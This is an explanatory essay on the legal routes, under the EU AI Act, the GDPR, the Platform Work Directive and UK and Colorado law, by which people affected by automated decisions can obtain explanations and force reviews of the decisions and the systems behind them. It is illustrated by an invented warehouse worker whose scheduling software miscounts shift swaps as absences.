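# How people affected by an AI system can force its review

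## What it takes to force a review

Employers, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets work, money or care. An affected party is any person or group whose work, rights, money or safety such a system changes, whether or not they use it themselves. Affected parties can usually complain but cannot require anyone to act. For some systems in some places, the law or a collective agreement gives them standing, a recognized right to start a procedure that someone else must carry out. That duty may fall on the deployer (the organization that uses the system in its own work), the provider (the organization that developed the system and supplies it under its own name) or a public authority.

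Marta, an invented worker, packs orders in a warehouse where software draws up the weekly rota. The software gives every worker a reliability score and uses it to hand out shifts and a small weekly bonus. In March, Marta's hours fall from 36 a week to 22, and she loses her bonus. She had twice swapped shifts with a colleague, with her supervisor's approval, and suspects the software records swapped shifts as absences.

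Marta could ask her supervisor to look again at her rota. This would be a decision review, in which someone re-examines one outcome for one person. She could also ask the warehouse to find out how the software treats swaps. This would be a system review, which examines the system, its use or its settings for everyone it affects. Neither review replaces the other, because a supervisor can restore Marta's hours by hand every Friday while the software keeps penalizing her colleagues, and an engineer can correct the swap rule without anyone repaying what Marta lost in March. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) therefore calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

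The warehouse might suspend the software or roll it back, either during a review or afterwards. Suspension is a temporary halt while someone investigates. Rollback is a return to what came before, which might be last month's version, the settings without the reliability score, or a supervisor with a spreadsheet. The warehouse could roll back without learning what went wrong, then reinstall the fault with the next update. It could also do a full system review while the software keeps running.

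Researchers differ on how much of this the word "contest" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) ties it to decision review. On this view, people can contest a decision when they have information to support a demand that the deployer revoke it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) includes wrong data about the person and evidence that the system neglected among the possible grounds. Marta's complaint is about wrong data, since her record shows two absences that never happened. But a rule added them, and it has presumably added false absences to other people's records, so her evidence also supports a system review.

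Real disputes are often about more than an individual decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of such disputes, found people challenging everything from single outputs to the assumptions behind a design. For example, critics of an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy objected that it oversimplified a complex social problem, so correcting one girl's score would not have resolved their objection.

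### The chain

Whatever its legal form, a route to review has to get through the same five links:

1. The affected party learns that the system exists and that it played a part in what happened.
2. The affected party has standing.
3. The complaint reaches someone with a duty to respond.
4. Someone able to find the fault carries out the review.
5. The reviewer can change or stop the system, or can make someone else do it.

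If a complaint had to pass five steps and had an 80% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, only about one complaint in three would get to the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, because a firm that hides its software probably also ignores letters about it, but the calculation shows why a route can look decent at every step and still fail most of the time.

In the warehouse, if the first link breaks, Marta doesn't know about the swap rule and blames her supervisor, who has never heard of it either. If she has no standing, a manager who receives her letter owes her no response and can thank her and file it. The fourth link, which is easy to overlook, breaks when the reviewer sees only the final score and the attendance record. That reviewer will confirm in good faith that Marta has two absences.

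The last link can fail even when everyone agrees about the fault. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on who can interrupt AI systems, describes the position of deployers under the European Union's AI Act. A deployer that knows of a danger must suspend its own use and notify the provider and the authority, but it has no say in whether the same system keeps running elsewhere. Marta's warehouse could switch the software off while the warehouse across the road kept using it.

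### From information to a halt

The powers of affected parties vary widely in strength. The weakest is a right to information. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them. A right to a hearing is the next weakest, because someone must receive and consider the complaint but need not do what it asks. Article 85 gives this kind of right. In the consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any person or organization with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, which is well short of a duty to investigate.

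A right to a reasoned answer goes further. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but the deployer does not have to reconsider the decision. *The Law of Stop* reports that from January 2027, Colorado's law will let a consumer who suffers an adverse outcome request human review and reconsideration, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both rights apply only to the individual decision and do not oblige anyone to review the system itself.

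A stronger power is to withhold consent that the deployer needs to go ahead. Individuals rarely have this power at work, but in some countries works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's employees) do. The strongest power is to halt the system, which the AI Act gives to authorities and not to affected parties. An authority that finds a system in breach must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on the national market.

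A power's place on this scale doesn't show how well it works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades governance arrangements partly by whether they are used. Outside authority to correct or halt a system gets the top grade, "strong", only if someone has demonstrably used it. Complaint channels that formally exist but are hard to use because of information, financial or procedural barriers count as "strained". By that standard, a modest right to a hearing, if people can find the form and a clerk reads it, may rate higher than a veto that nobody has ever used.

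### Who counts as affected

Marta's case is easy compared with that of a job applicant who was rejected by a screening tool before any human read the application, and who was never told about the tool. The applicant is affected on any definition, and Article 86 would in principle entitle them to an explanation, but they will not ask for one because they think a recruiter turned them down. Wider standing would not help, because they still would not know that a tool was used.

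It is hard to decide which bystanders count as affected. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help, because nobody made a decision about the pedestrian. Article 85 would at least allow a complaint if the robot's maker broke the Act. Or suppose an algorithm cuts someone's benefits and their flatmate now pays the whole rent. If the flatmate counts as affected, the landlord may too, and perhaps the shop on the corner. No definition settles this neatly. A workable answer is to give people less power the further they are from the decision, so that anybody may report a fault but only the person the decision was about may demand reasons. Articles 85 and 86 together do roughly this.

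Aggregate harm is the most awkward case because it may not show in any single decision. Suppose the warehouse software gives women 4% fewer hours than men with the same record. No single rota looks wrong, and any one woman might have had a short week anyway. Decision review cannot find the fault because it shows only across many people's rotas. No individual worker has those, so someone has to act for the group. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that consumer organizations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. That may help borrowers or patients, but it is unlikely to help warehouse staff, who are not dealing with their employer as consumers.

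### Whether complaints should have this force

The main argument for giving affected parties standing is that they see faults the operator misses or has reason to ignore. Only Marta, her colleague and her supervisor know that the absences were swaps, and the warehouse has little incentive to look because it saves a little money on every bonus it wrongly withholds. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* offers some support, finding that where AI systems had caused tangible harm to identifiable people, those people usually started the challenge. But the study covered only disputes that happened, so it cannot show how often such people were right or how many faults went unchallenged. *The Law of Stop* partly weakens the argument by pointing out that banks, hospitals and airlines often run into AI failures before the provider does and are often better placed to detect harm. A bank, for example,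 can see thousands of cases, while a customer sees only their own.

Abiri makes a different argument, which holds even if complainants are wrong. People more readily accept decisions that go against them when they get reasons and a credible review. An accurate system that offers neither will still seem arbitrary to them.

Reviews also have drawbacks. They take time from people who understand the system, and there are usually few of them. Some complainants will be mistaken, since it is hard to tell bad software from a bad week. Others will complain for tactical reasons, whether they are a union in the middle of pay talks, a competitor, or a rejected applicant with nothing to lose. Halting a useful system also hurts the people it was serving. If the warehouse switches off the software, everyone may have to wait until Sunday night for next week's rota.

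How much these costs matter depends on numbers that a court or legislator rarely has. Suppose a system review of the warehouse software costs €20,000, and the swap fault, if it is real, costs 400 workers an average of €10 a week each in lost bonuses, or €208,000 a year. If the fault would otherwise last a year, the review is worth its cost once the chance that Marta is right passes about 10%. But the warehouse pays for the review and keeps the bonuses its workers lose, so it would never order the review on financial grounds alone. This seems to me the best reason for making some reviews compulsory. The same arithmetic is also a reason not to let every complaint trigger a review, because at a 1% chance the review would waste money.

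The cost objection is much stronger against a power to halt a system than against a power to ask for a review. Legislators have mostly responded by keeping the powers weak, with wording such as "commercially reasonable" in Colorado and "taken into account" in Europe. Another option is to schedule reviews. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities periodically evaluate and re-commission their AI systems, alongside channels for recourse. Tactical complaints can't trigger a scheduled review, but scheduled reviews are slow, and an auditor who works from the warehouse's records will find Marta's two absences in them.

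### The EU AI Act since July 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI by risk. The Act bans some practices, such as using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It allows high-risk systems but imposes many duties, most of them on the provider and some on the deployer. It requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and adds no rules for minimal-risk software such as spam filters. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, on which many other products run.

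*AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It can be a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I), or it can serve a use listed in Annex III, in areas that include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Providers can use a "filter" to exempt an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task. They make that assessment themselves, though an authority can overrule it.

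Marta's software probably belongs in the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk, according to *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, suggests that a workplace tool is likely to fall outside the class if its function is purely logistical and it does not shape outcomes. Marta's software is hard to describe that way because its score decides who works.

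The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards and national authorities were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
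| 27 July 2026 | The amendments; collective actions by consumer organizations |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, enforcement and, formally, Articles 73, 85 and 86 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

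The amendments gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026. Of the rules on high-risk systems, the amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties, including the deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to notify people. The rights to complain (Article 85) and to an explanation (Article 86) and the provider's duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) are outside those sections and kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

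So far, only the right to complain works in practice. The Commission explained in a December 2025 presentation, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 binds nobody even if it applies. The same reasoning covers incident reports, which only providers of high-risk systems must file. That is presumably why the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, date the reporting duty for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. An online edition of the law, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* page, gives 2 August 2026 instead.

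Article 85 has no such limit, because it covers infringements of any provision. Anyone can already complain about a prohibited practice or an undisclosed chatbot. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced an online complaint tool for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. Most other complaints go to national authorities, but in the summer of 2026 several member states had not yet appointed all of theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Marta could file a complaint today, but she would struggle to name a provision that the scheduling software breaks.

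Waiting until December 2027 may not help her either. Under the amended Article 111(2), apart from the rules on prohibited practices, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) According to the recitals, if one unit was sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A warehouse that buys its first copy in 2029 could therefore owe its workers no explanation under Article 86, if the provider sold the same product to someone else before the date and has not significantly changed the design since. For software that changes every month, whether the Act applies will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

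## Finding out that an AI system is in use and what it did

Marta at least knows that software draws up her rota, but she doesn't know what it has recorded about her or what it does with the record. Without that information, she can't show that anything went wrong. In the European Union, she can find out in several ways. Two come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and binds the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. The others come from the AI Act.

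| Route | What the person learns | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice (GDPR Articles 13 and 14) | That the controller makes solely automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | When the controller collects the data; within a month if the data come from someone else | The person already knows; for data from elsewhere, also disproportionate effort |
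| Access request (GDPR Article 15) | A copy of their data, plus the same facts about automated decisions | One month, or three for complex requests | Other people's rights, including trade secrets; restrictions in national law |
| Notice to workers and their representatives (AI Act Article 26(7)) | That they will be subject to a high-risk system | Before use | None stated |
| Notice to individuals (AI Act Article 26(11)) | That they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions | None stated | Police use follows separate rules |
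| Explanation (AI Act Article 86) | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | None stated | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in other laws; cases that another EU right already covers |
| EU database (AI Act Articles 49 and 71) | Which high-risk systems are on the market and which public bodies use them | Registration before sale or use | Entries for policing, migration and border control are not public |

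### Notices

The notices matter most to people who don't suspect that an AI system was involved, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, because every other way of finding out depends on someone looking for it.

The GDPR's duty to disclose automated decision-making covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If Marta's supervisor glances at each rota before posting it, the warehouse can argue that a human decides and leave the software's logic out of the notice. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. The notice also comes too early, because the warehouse gives it when it collects the data. Most employees get it in a stack of papers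 on their first day, so Marta may have signed for a paragraph about automated scheduling three years before it mattered.

The AI Act's requirement to notify individuals also covers systems that only assist a human decision. Under *Article 26*, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they start using a high-risk system at work. According to *Recital 92*, workers need this information even where other laws on informing and consulting them do not apply, so a warehouse with no works council would still have to tell its staff.

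Both duties start on 2 December 2027, and neither requires the deployer to disclose what the system concluded about anyone. A one-sentence notice would satisfy the articles as worded, though a recital adds that individuals should also be told the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation. A deployer that gives no notice could be fined for breaching Article 26. EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended Act, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so each member state sets its own penalty for refusing an explanation.

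Little public evidence shows how many people know when an AI system has judged them. Surveys can't easily measure this, because a rejected applicant who is unaware that AI was involved will say in good faith that it wasn't. A researcher would have to compare people's answers with deployers' records, which deployers have little reason to share.

### Registers

The EU database is meant to let anyone look up a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what each entry must contain. The provider gives its name, the product's name and purpose, a short description of the inputs and operating logic, the countries where the product is on the market, and the instructions for use. Providers that consider their system exempt from the high-risk class must also register it, but with a shorter entry. Public bodies register their own use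 of a system and add summaries of their impact assessments.

If Marta can get the scheduling product's name from a login screen, she could look it up in the database, but the entry wouldn't show that her warehouse uses it, because private deployers don't register anything. The instructions for use are probably the most useful part of the entry for her, because Article 13 requires them to include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

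People cannot yet look up AI systems in the EU's high-risk database. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will not establish it until the second half of 2027, although the amendments left the separate article on the duty to register as it was. On the Commission's reading of the delayed classification rules, companies do not have to register yet, even though that article might seem to have required it since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proof-of-concept site, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes the planned database.

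The database will also have gaps when it opens, because the Act largely exempts older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that even older systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so a claimant whose welfare office bought its software in 2025 may not find it in the database until then.

The Netherlands already has a national register for its public sector, the Dutch Algorithm Register, which listed 1,424 entries in 2026. One describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. The entry shows that the algorithm is in use and that the inspectorate has done a data protection impact assessment. It also gives the date and time the entry was last changed. That date doesn't reliably show when the algorithm last changed, because correcting a typo in the entry updates it, while altering the decision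 tree may not.

Judging how complete a register is requires an inventory of the algorithms it should cover. The Dutch tax authority has made one. According to a 2025 letter from the Ministry of Finance, the authority had 84 "impactful" algorithms (a category below high-risk AI) and had dealt with 39 of them, which produced 35 register entries. The benefits agency, which had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud in the childcare benefits scandal, was to follow in 2026.

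Other ministries had made no more progress. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs counted 19 registered algorithms across its organizations, ten from a single agency and none from its own core department. Outsiders cannot tell whether the core department has no algorithms or has not yet listed them. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, passed several motions about the slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In a plan sent to the Tweede Kamer that year, one ministry postponed completing its list of impactful algorithms until the end of 2026. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, nonetheless finds that the organizations most open about their algorithms are often public, and that smaller organizations lag because they lack staff. If even the most open organizations have incomplete registers,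 a voluntary register for private employers would probably be close to empty.

### The right to an explanation

Until the AI Act's rules apply, Marta's best tool is an access request under the GDPR. The leading judgment on what such a request can obtain came from a case about a phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It then supplied nothing beyond what it had already sent CK, which was a score showing very good credit standing and a note that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score was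 hard to reconcile with the refusal of such a small contract. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to act because it thought the firm had already provided enough information.

CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to tell CK. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), more than five years after CK had first won. The Court held that "meaningful information about the logic involved" means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a controller cannot simply send a formula or a description of every step. The controller need not hand over the full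 algorithm, but it cannot refuse to explain the system on the grounds that it is too complex. For a profile like CK's, it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The word "actually" means that if the firm used one profile for the phone company and showed CK another, it must explain how it arrived at the first.

This is a single case, but it shows why the share of access requests that get a reply would be a poor measure of how well the right works. Dun & Bradstreet replied to CK, who could tell that something was wrong only because the score contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent a mediocre score with the same note about equal weighting, the reply would have looked adequate.

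Article 86 of the AI Act will matter mainly where the GDPR right to an explanation does not apply, because Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output. It adds nothing if the GDPR already gives the person an explanation.

### A lawful answer that doesn't help

Suppose Marta asks for an explanation and the warehouse writes back: "Your rota reflects your reliability score, which we calculate from your attendance over the past twelve weeks. You had two absences. Without them you would have scored 92 instead of 71 and received 36 hours instead of 22."

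This letter is short and clear, names the data, and shows how a different record would have changed the result, so it could well pass the Court's test. It also presents the fault as Marta's. The software did apply that procedure to those two absences, but the letter doesn't mention that they were swaps, so a reader who didn't know Marta would conclude that she should miss less work.

The Court of Justice of the European Union designed the explanation to help a person contest a decision about themselves, and it is not much use for testing a system. Marta would learn more from her raw data. A copy of her attendance record would show the dates of the two absences, which she would recognize as the days she swapped. The opening words of Article 15(1) give her the right to check her data, which is separate from the right to an explanation, so she should ask for both. She should also ask for every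 score the software has given her, since scores are personal data too.

She still can't tell from her own record whether a rule or a careless clerk caused the error. She would need other people's records, which she has no right to see, but her colleagues are entitled to request their own. If ten people who have swapped shifts do this and compare the answers, a swap rule will be obvious.

Pooling requests works much less well for detecting small differences between groups. The 4% gap in hours between women and men is about 1.4 hours on a 36-hour week. If workers' average hours have a standard deviation of six hours, a statistical test would need data from about 270 women and 270 men to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, but the warehouse employs 400 people. Only the provider, if it has data from many warehouses, would have much chance of finding such a fault.

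### What to ask for

Someone who wants a system review should therefore ask about the software as well as about themselves. Marta's letter might contain these questions:

- Which version of the software produced my rota, and when did anyone last change the software or its settings? An update in February would explain why her hours fell in March.
- What is the reliability score for? If the provider built it to predict staffing gaps and the warehouse uses it to award bonuses, Marta has found a problem before seeing any data.
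- Which inputs go into the score, and where does each come from? The absences may come from a time clock that holds no record of approved swaps.
- How often is the score wrong, and is it wrong more often for some groups, such as women or part-timers?
- Who can override the score or switch it off, and what evidence would they need? *The Law of Stop* treats the authority to stop a system and the evidence that justifies a stop as separate design questions, and a deployer may have settled neither.

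The GDPR entitles Marta to her data and the purpose of the processing and, if the decision is solely automated, to the logic behind it. It gives her no clear right to the version history, the error rates or the name of the person who can turn the score off. The warehouse may answer anyway, since these facts would embarrass it only if something were wrong, and a refusal would be worth attaching to a later complaint. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out, so the warehouse should then be able to name someone.

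Marta should also ask the warehouse to preserve its logs, the automatic records of what the software did. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If she writes in July about a rota from March and the warehouse takes the full three months to reply, the March logs may be gone before she gets an answer.

### The case for secrecy

Operators have good reasons to keep some information secret. A scoring method can be a vendor's main product. Dun & Bradstreet claimed protection for its calculation logic and the exact sources of its data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. EU law protects such information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Disclosure can also help people game the score. If the warehouse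 reveals that the score ignores lateness under 15 minutes, some people will arrive 14 minutes late. Checking a score properly may also mean looking at other people's data, which the controller must protect.

These are good arguments for withholding exact weights and thresholds, but weak ones for withholding most of what Marta needs. No competitor would pay to learn that the software counts swapped shifts as absences, and workers could game that rule only by refusing to swap. Secrecy also hurts the deployer, because a warehouse that accepts a vendor's refusal to explain its product can't find the fault either.

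Austrian law generally denied access to information whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national law cannot decide the matter in advance this way. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit the answer but should not lead to a refusal of all information. The controller has little basis for objecting that the authority will leak the information, because the authority's staff are bound to professional secrecy and the GDPR already lets them demand whatever they need for their work.

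The Viennese court had also consulted an expert, who concluded that CK needed, at a minimum, the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK on every factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check the answer, the expert said, the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. These disclosures would come much closer to exposing a fault than the concise explanation the Court of Justice settled on. They also raise both of the firm's objections, because they include the formula and other people's scores.

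Showing the material only to a judge or an authority protects the secret, but it can hide the fault from the only person who would recognize it. A judge who reads that the software records an absence whenever a scheduled worker fails to clock in will think the rule is sensible, while Marta would see the problem at once. In trade-secret litigation, EU law deals with this by requiring that any group given restricted access include at least one individual from each side, along with the lawyers, all bound to confidentiality. The Court of Justice did not require the same for access requests, but its ruling does not stop a national court from doing so. If a works council has the right to its own expert, that expert can sometimes fill the same role.

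## Contesting a decision and getting the system behind it reviewed

Marta's attendance record now shows that her two absences were approved swaps. A reasonable supervisor would restore her hours and her bonus, and many disputes presumably end that way. If her supervisor refuses, she needs a right to contest the rota, but most such rights cover only some decisions.

### Which decisions qualify

Article 22 of the GDPR, like the duty to disclose automated decisions, applies only if a machine decides alone and the effects are legal or similarly significant. Refusing someone a loan has such an effect, but showing them a badly chosen advert usually doesn't. The cut from 36 hours to 22 took away almost 40% of Marta's working time, so it probably meets the second condition.

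A controller may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards, so a welfare claimant may face a different procedure from a borrower. A decision without any of these three grounds is unlawful, even if someone reviews it afterwards.

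A lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete what was wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and a rough outline of its method, but argued that it made no automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR because it only provided information and its customers decided whom to lend to. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling in 2023 (case C-634/21) that a score is itself a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it usually couldn't give, while the agency that could give one would owe the applicant nothing. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

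In Marta's case, a single employer runs the software and posts the rota, so the argument will be about whether her supervisor really decides anything. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

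Marta should therefore ask how often her supervisor changes a draft rota. The warehouse posts about 1,600 rotas a month, one per worker per week. If the supervisor changed three of them, the software is deciding. But if the supervisor changed 300, the warehouse can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even though the false absences shaped the draft the supervisor started from. A mediocre human check can thus take away people's right to contest a decision without improving the decision.

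### Who reviews, and by when

Newer laws draw the line in other places.

| Law | Decisions covered | Review | Duty to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | By a person acting for the controller; answer due in one month, or three for complex requests | None in the article |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Taken or supported by an automated system, about people who work through a platform | By the platform; written answer due in two weeks | Yes, if the decision infringed the person's rights |
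| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | By a person acting for the controller; no deadline in these articles | None in these articles |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Adverse outcomes for consumers | By a human, to the extent commercially reasonable | None attached to the review |

Article 22 specifies almost nothing about the reviewer. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including whatever the person submits. The reviewer does not have to be independent, so the warehouse could give Marta's complaint to the manager who bought the software. Abiri goes further, asking for a separate appeals unit, an outside body to escalate to, short published deadlines, and a rule that silence does not count as a refusal. Abiri would also give reviewers access to material about the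 system whenever the reasons for an individual decision depend on it. That access would help Marta most, because the fault lies in the software's rule on swaps.

The Platform Work Directive gives the strongest of the four rights. It covers people who drive, deliver or do other work through a digital platform, including many who are self-employed. They or their representatives can request a review of any decision that an automated system took or supported, even if a person approved it. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. A human must make the most serious decisions, such as closing an account.

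Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has notified, though a notified law may still implement Article 11 badly. Because a directive does not by itself bind private companies, a courier in a state that missed the deadline cannot enforce Article 11 directly against a private platform. National courts must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

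Article 11 also excludes self-employed workers who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms, because that regulation has its own complaint procedure. The EU is now repealing much of that regulation. A Council of the EU (2026) draft would keep the definitions and the complaint procedure for now, because the directive refers to them. Without them, some couriers could be unable to contest a decision under either law.

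The directive does not help Marta, because she is an ordinary employee. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want the EU to give all workers an independent human review and to require employers to suspend harmful systems. They would put these rules in the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission hoped to propose in December 2026. They cite a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management, so the gap they describe is large.

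The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from the EU's general prohibition by allowing most solely automated decisions, with stricter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. But the controller must tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which makes the argument about Marta's supervisor part of the statutory test. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so the scope of the right could change without a new Act.

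Colorado's original AI law of 2024 required human review of an appeal "if technically feasible". The 2027 version limits the requirement to what is "commercially reasonable", so it now depends on cost instead of technology. If a review takes half an hour and the reviewer costs $40 an hour, each review costs $20. A mortgage lender could hardly call that unreasonable, but a landlord, who makes the first judgment about what is reasonable, might object to paying $6,000 if all 300 rejected applicants for one apartment appealed.

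### How Article 22 may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package on data law, separate from the amendments to the AI Act. People would lose the general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the article would instead list the conditions under which controllers may make them. A controller could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

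The change to the contract test would probably matter more in practice. At present, a lender struggles to show that automated decisions are necessary for its contracts if a clerk could easily make them. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that a clerk could decide would no longer count against the lender, although borrowers could still contest the result.

National governments seem to want less change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council of the EU text that appeared to drop the restructuring. The Council's May 2026 draft again words the article as a right not to be subject to such decisions, and keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. One of its recitals still addresses decisions that a human could also have taken, so the contract test may still be loosened. In June, the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026)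 reported broad agreement on most of the GDPR changes and did not list Article 22 among the open issues.

The member states settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should have its own by February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two can negotiate only after that. The current Article 22 applies until they finish.

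The same package could make evidence harder to collect. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer could try to use this against anyone in a pay dispute. Under the Council's May draft, the controller would have to show abusive intent, and repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. But the draft lists a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as one example of abuse. If ten of Marta's colleagues sent identical requests while she was suing, the warehouse would surely cite that example.

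### Rights that reach the system

If Marta wins a review under Article 22, the warehouse only has to reconsider her rota. The UK and Colorado rights have the same limit. *The Law of Stop* finds this limit typical of US state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

The Platform Work Directive is the exception among the four. When a platform's decision has infringed a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the system or ceasing to use it. A single successful complaint can therefore trigger a duty that protects everyone on the platform. Article 10 also requires platforms, at least every two years, to evaluate how automated decisions affect their workers, with the workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high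 risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, the same duty applies.

The phrase "where appropriate" is the weak point, because the platform makes the first decision about what is appropriate. It could retrain one employee and count that as a step. But a worker who loses an account a second time for the same reason would have good evidence that the first step failed.

Article 5 of the GDPR offers a less obvious way to reach other people's cases. It requires a controller to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay, and this covers everyone whose data it holds. Once Marta has shown that a rule turns approved swaps into absences, the warehouse knows that other records are probably wrong too, and it would struggle to argue that correcting only hers was reasonable. Marta has no procedure for enforcing her colleagues' rights, though, so she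 would have to persuade them to ask for corrections themselves or take the matter to a regulator.

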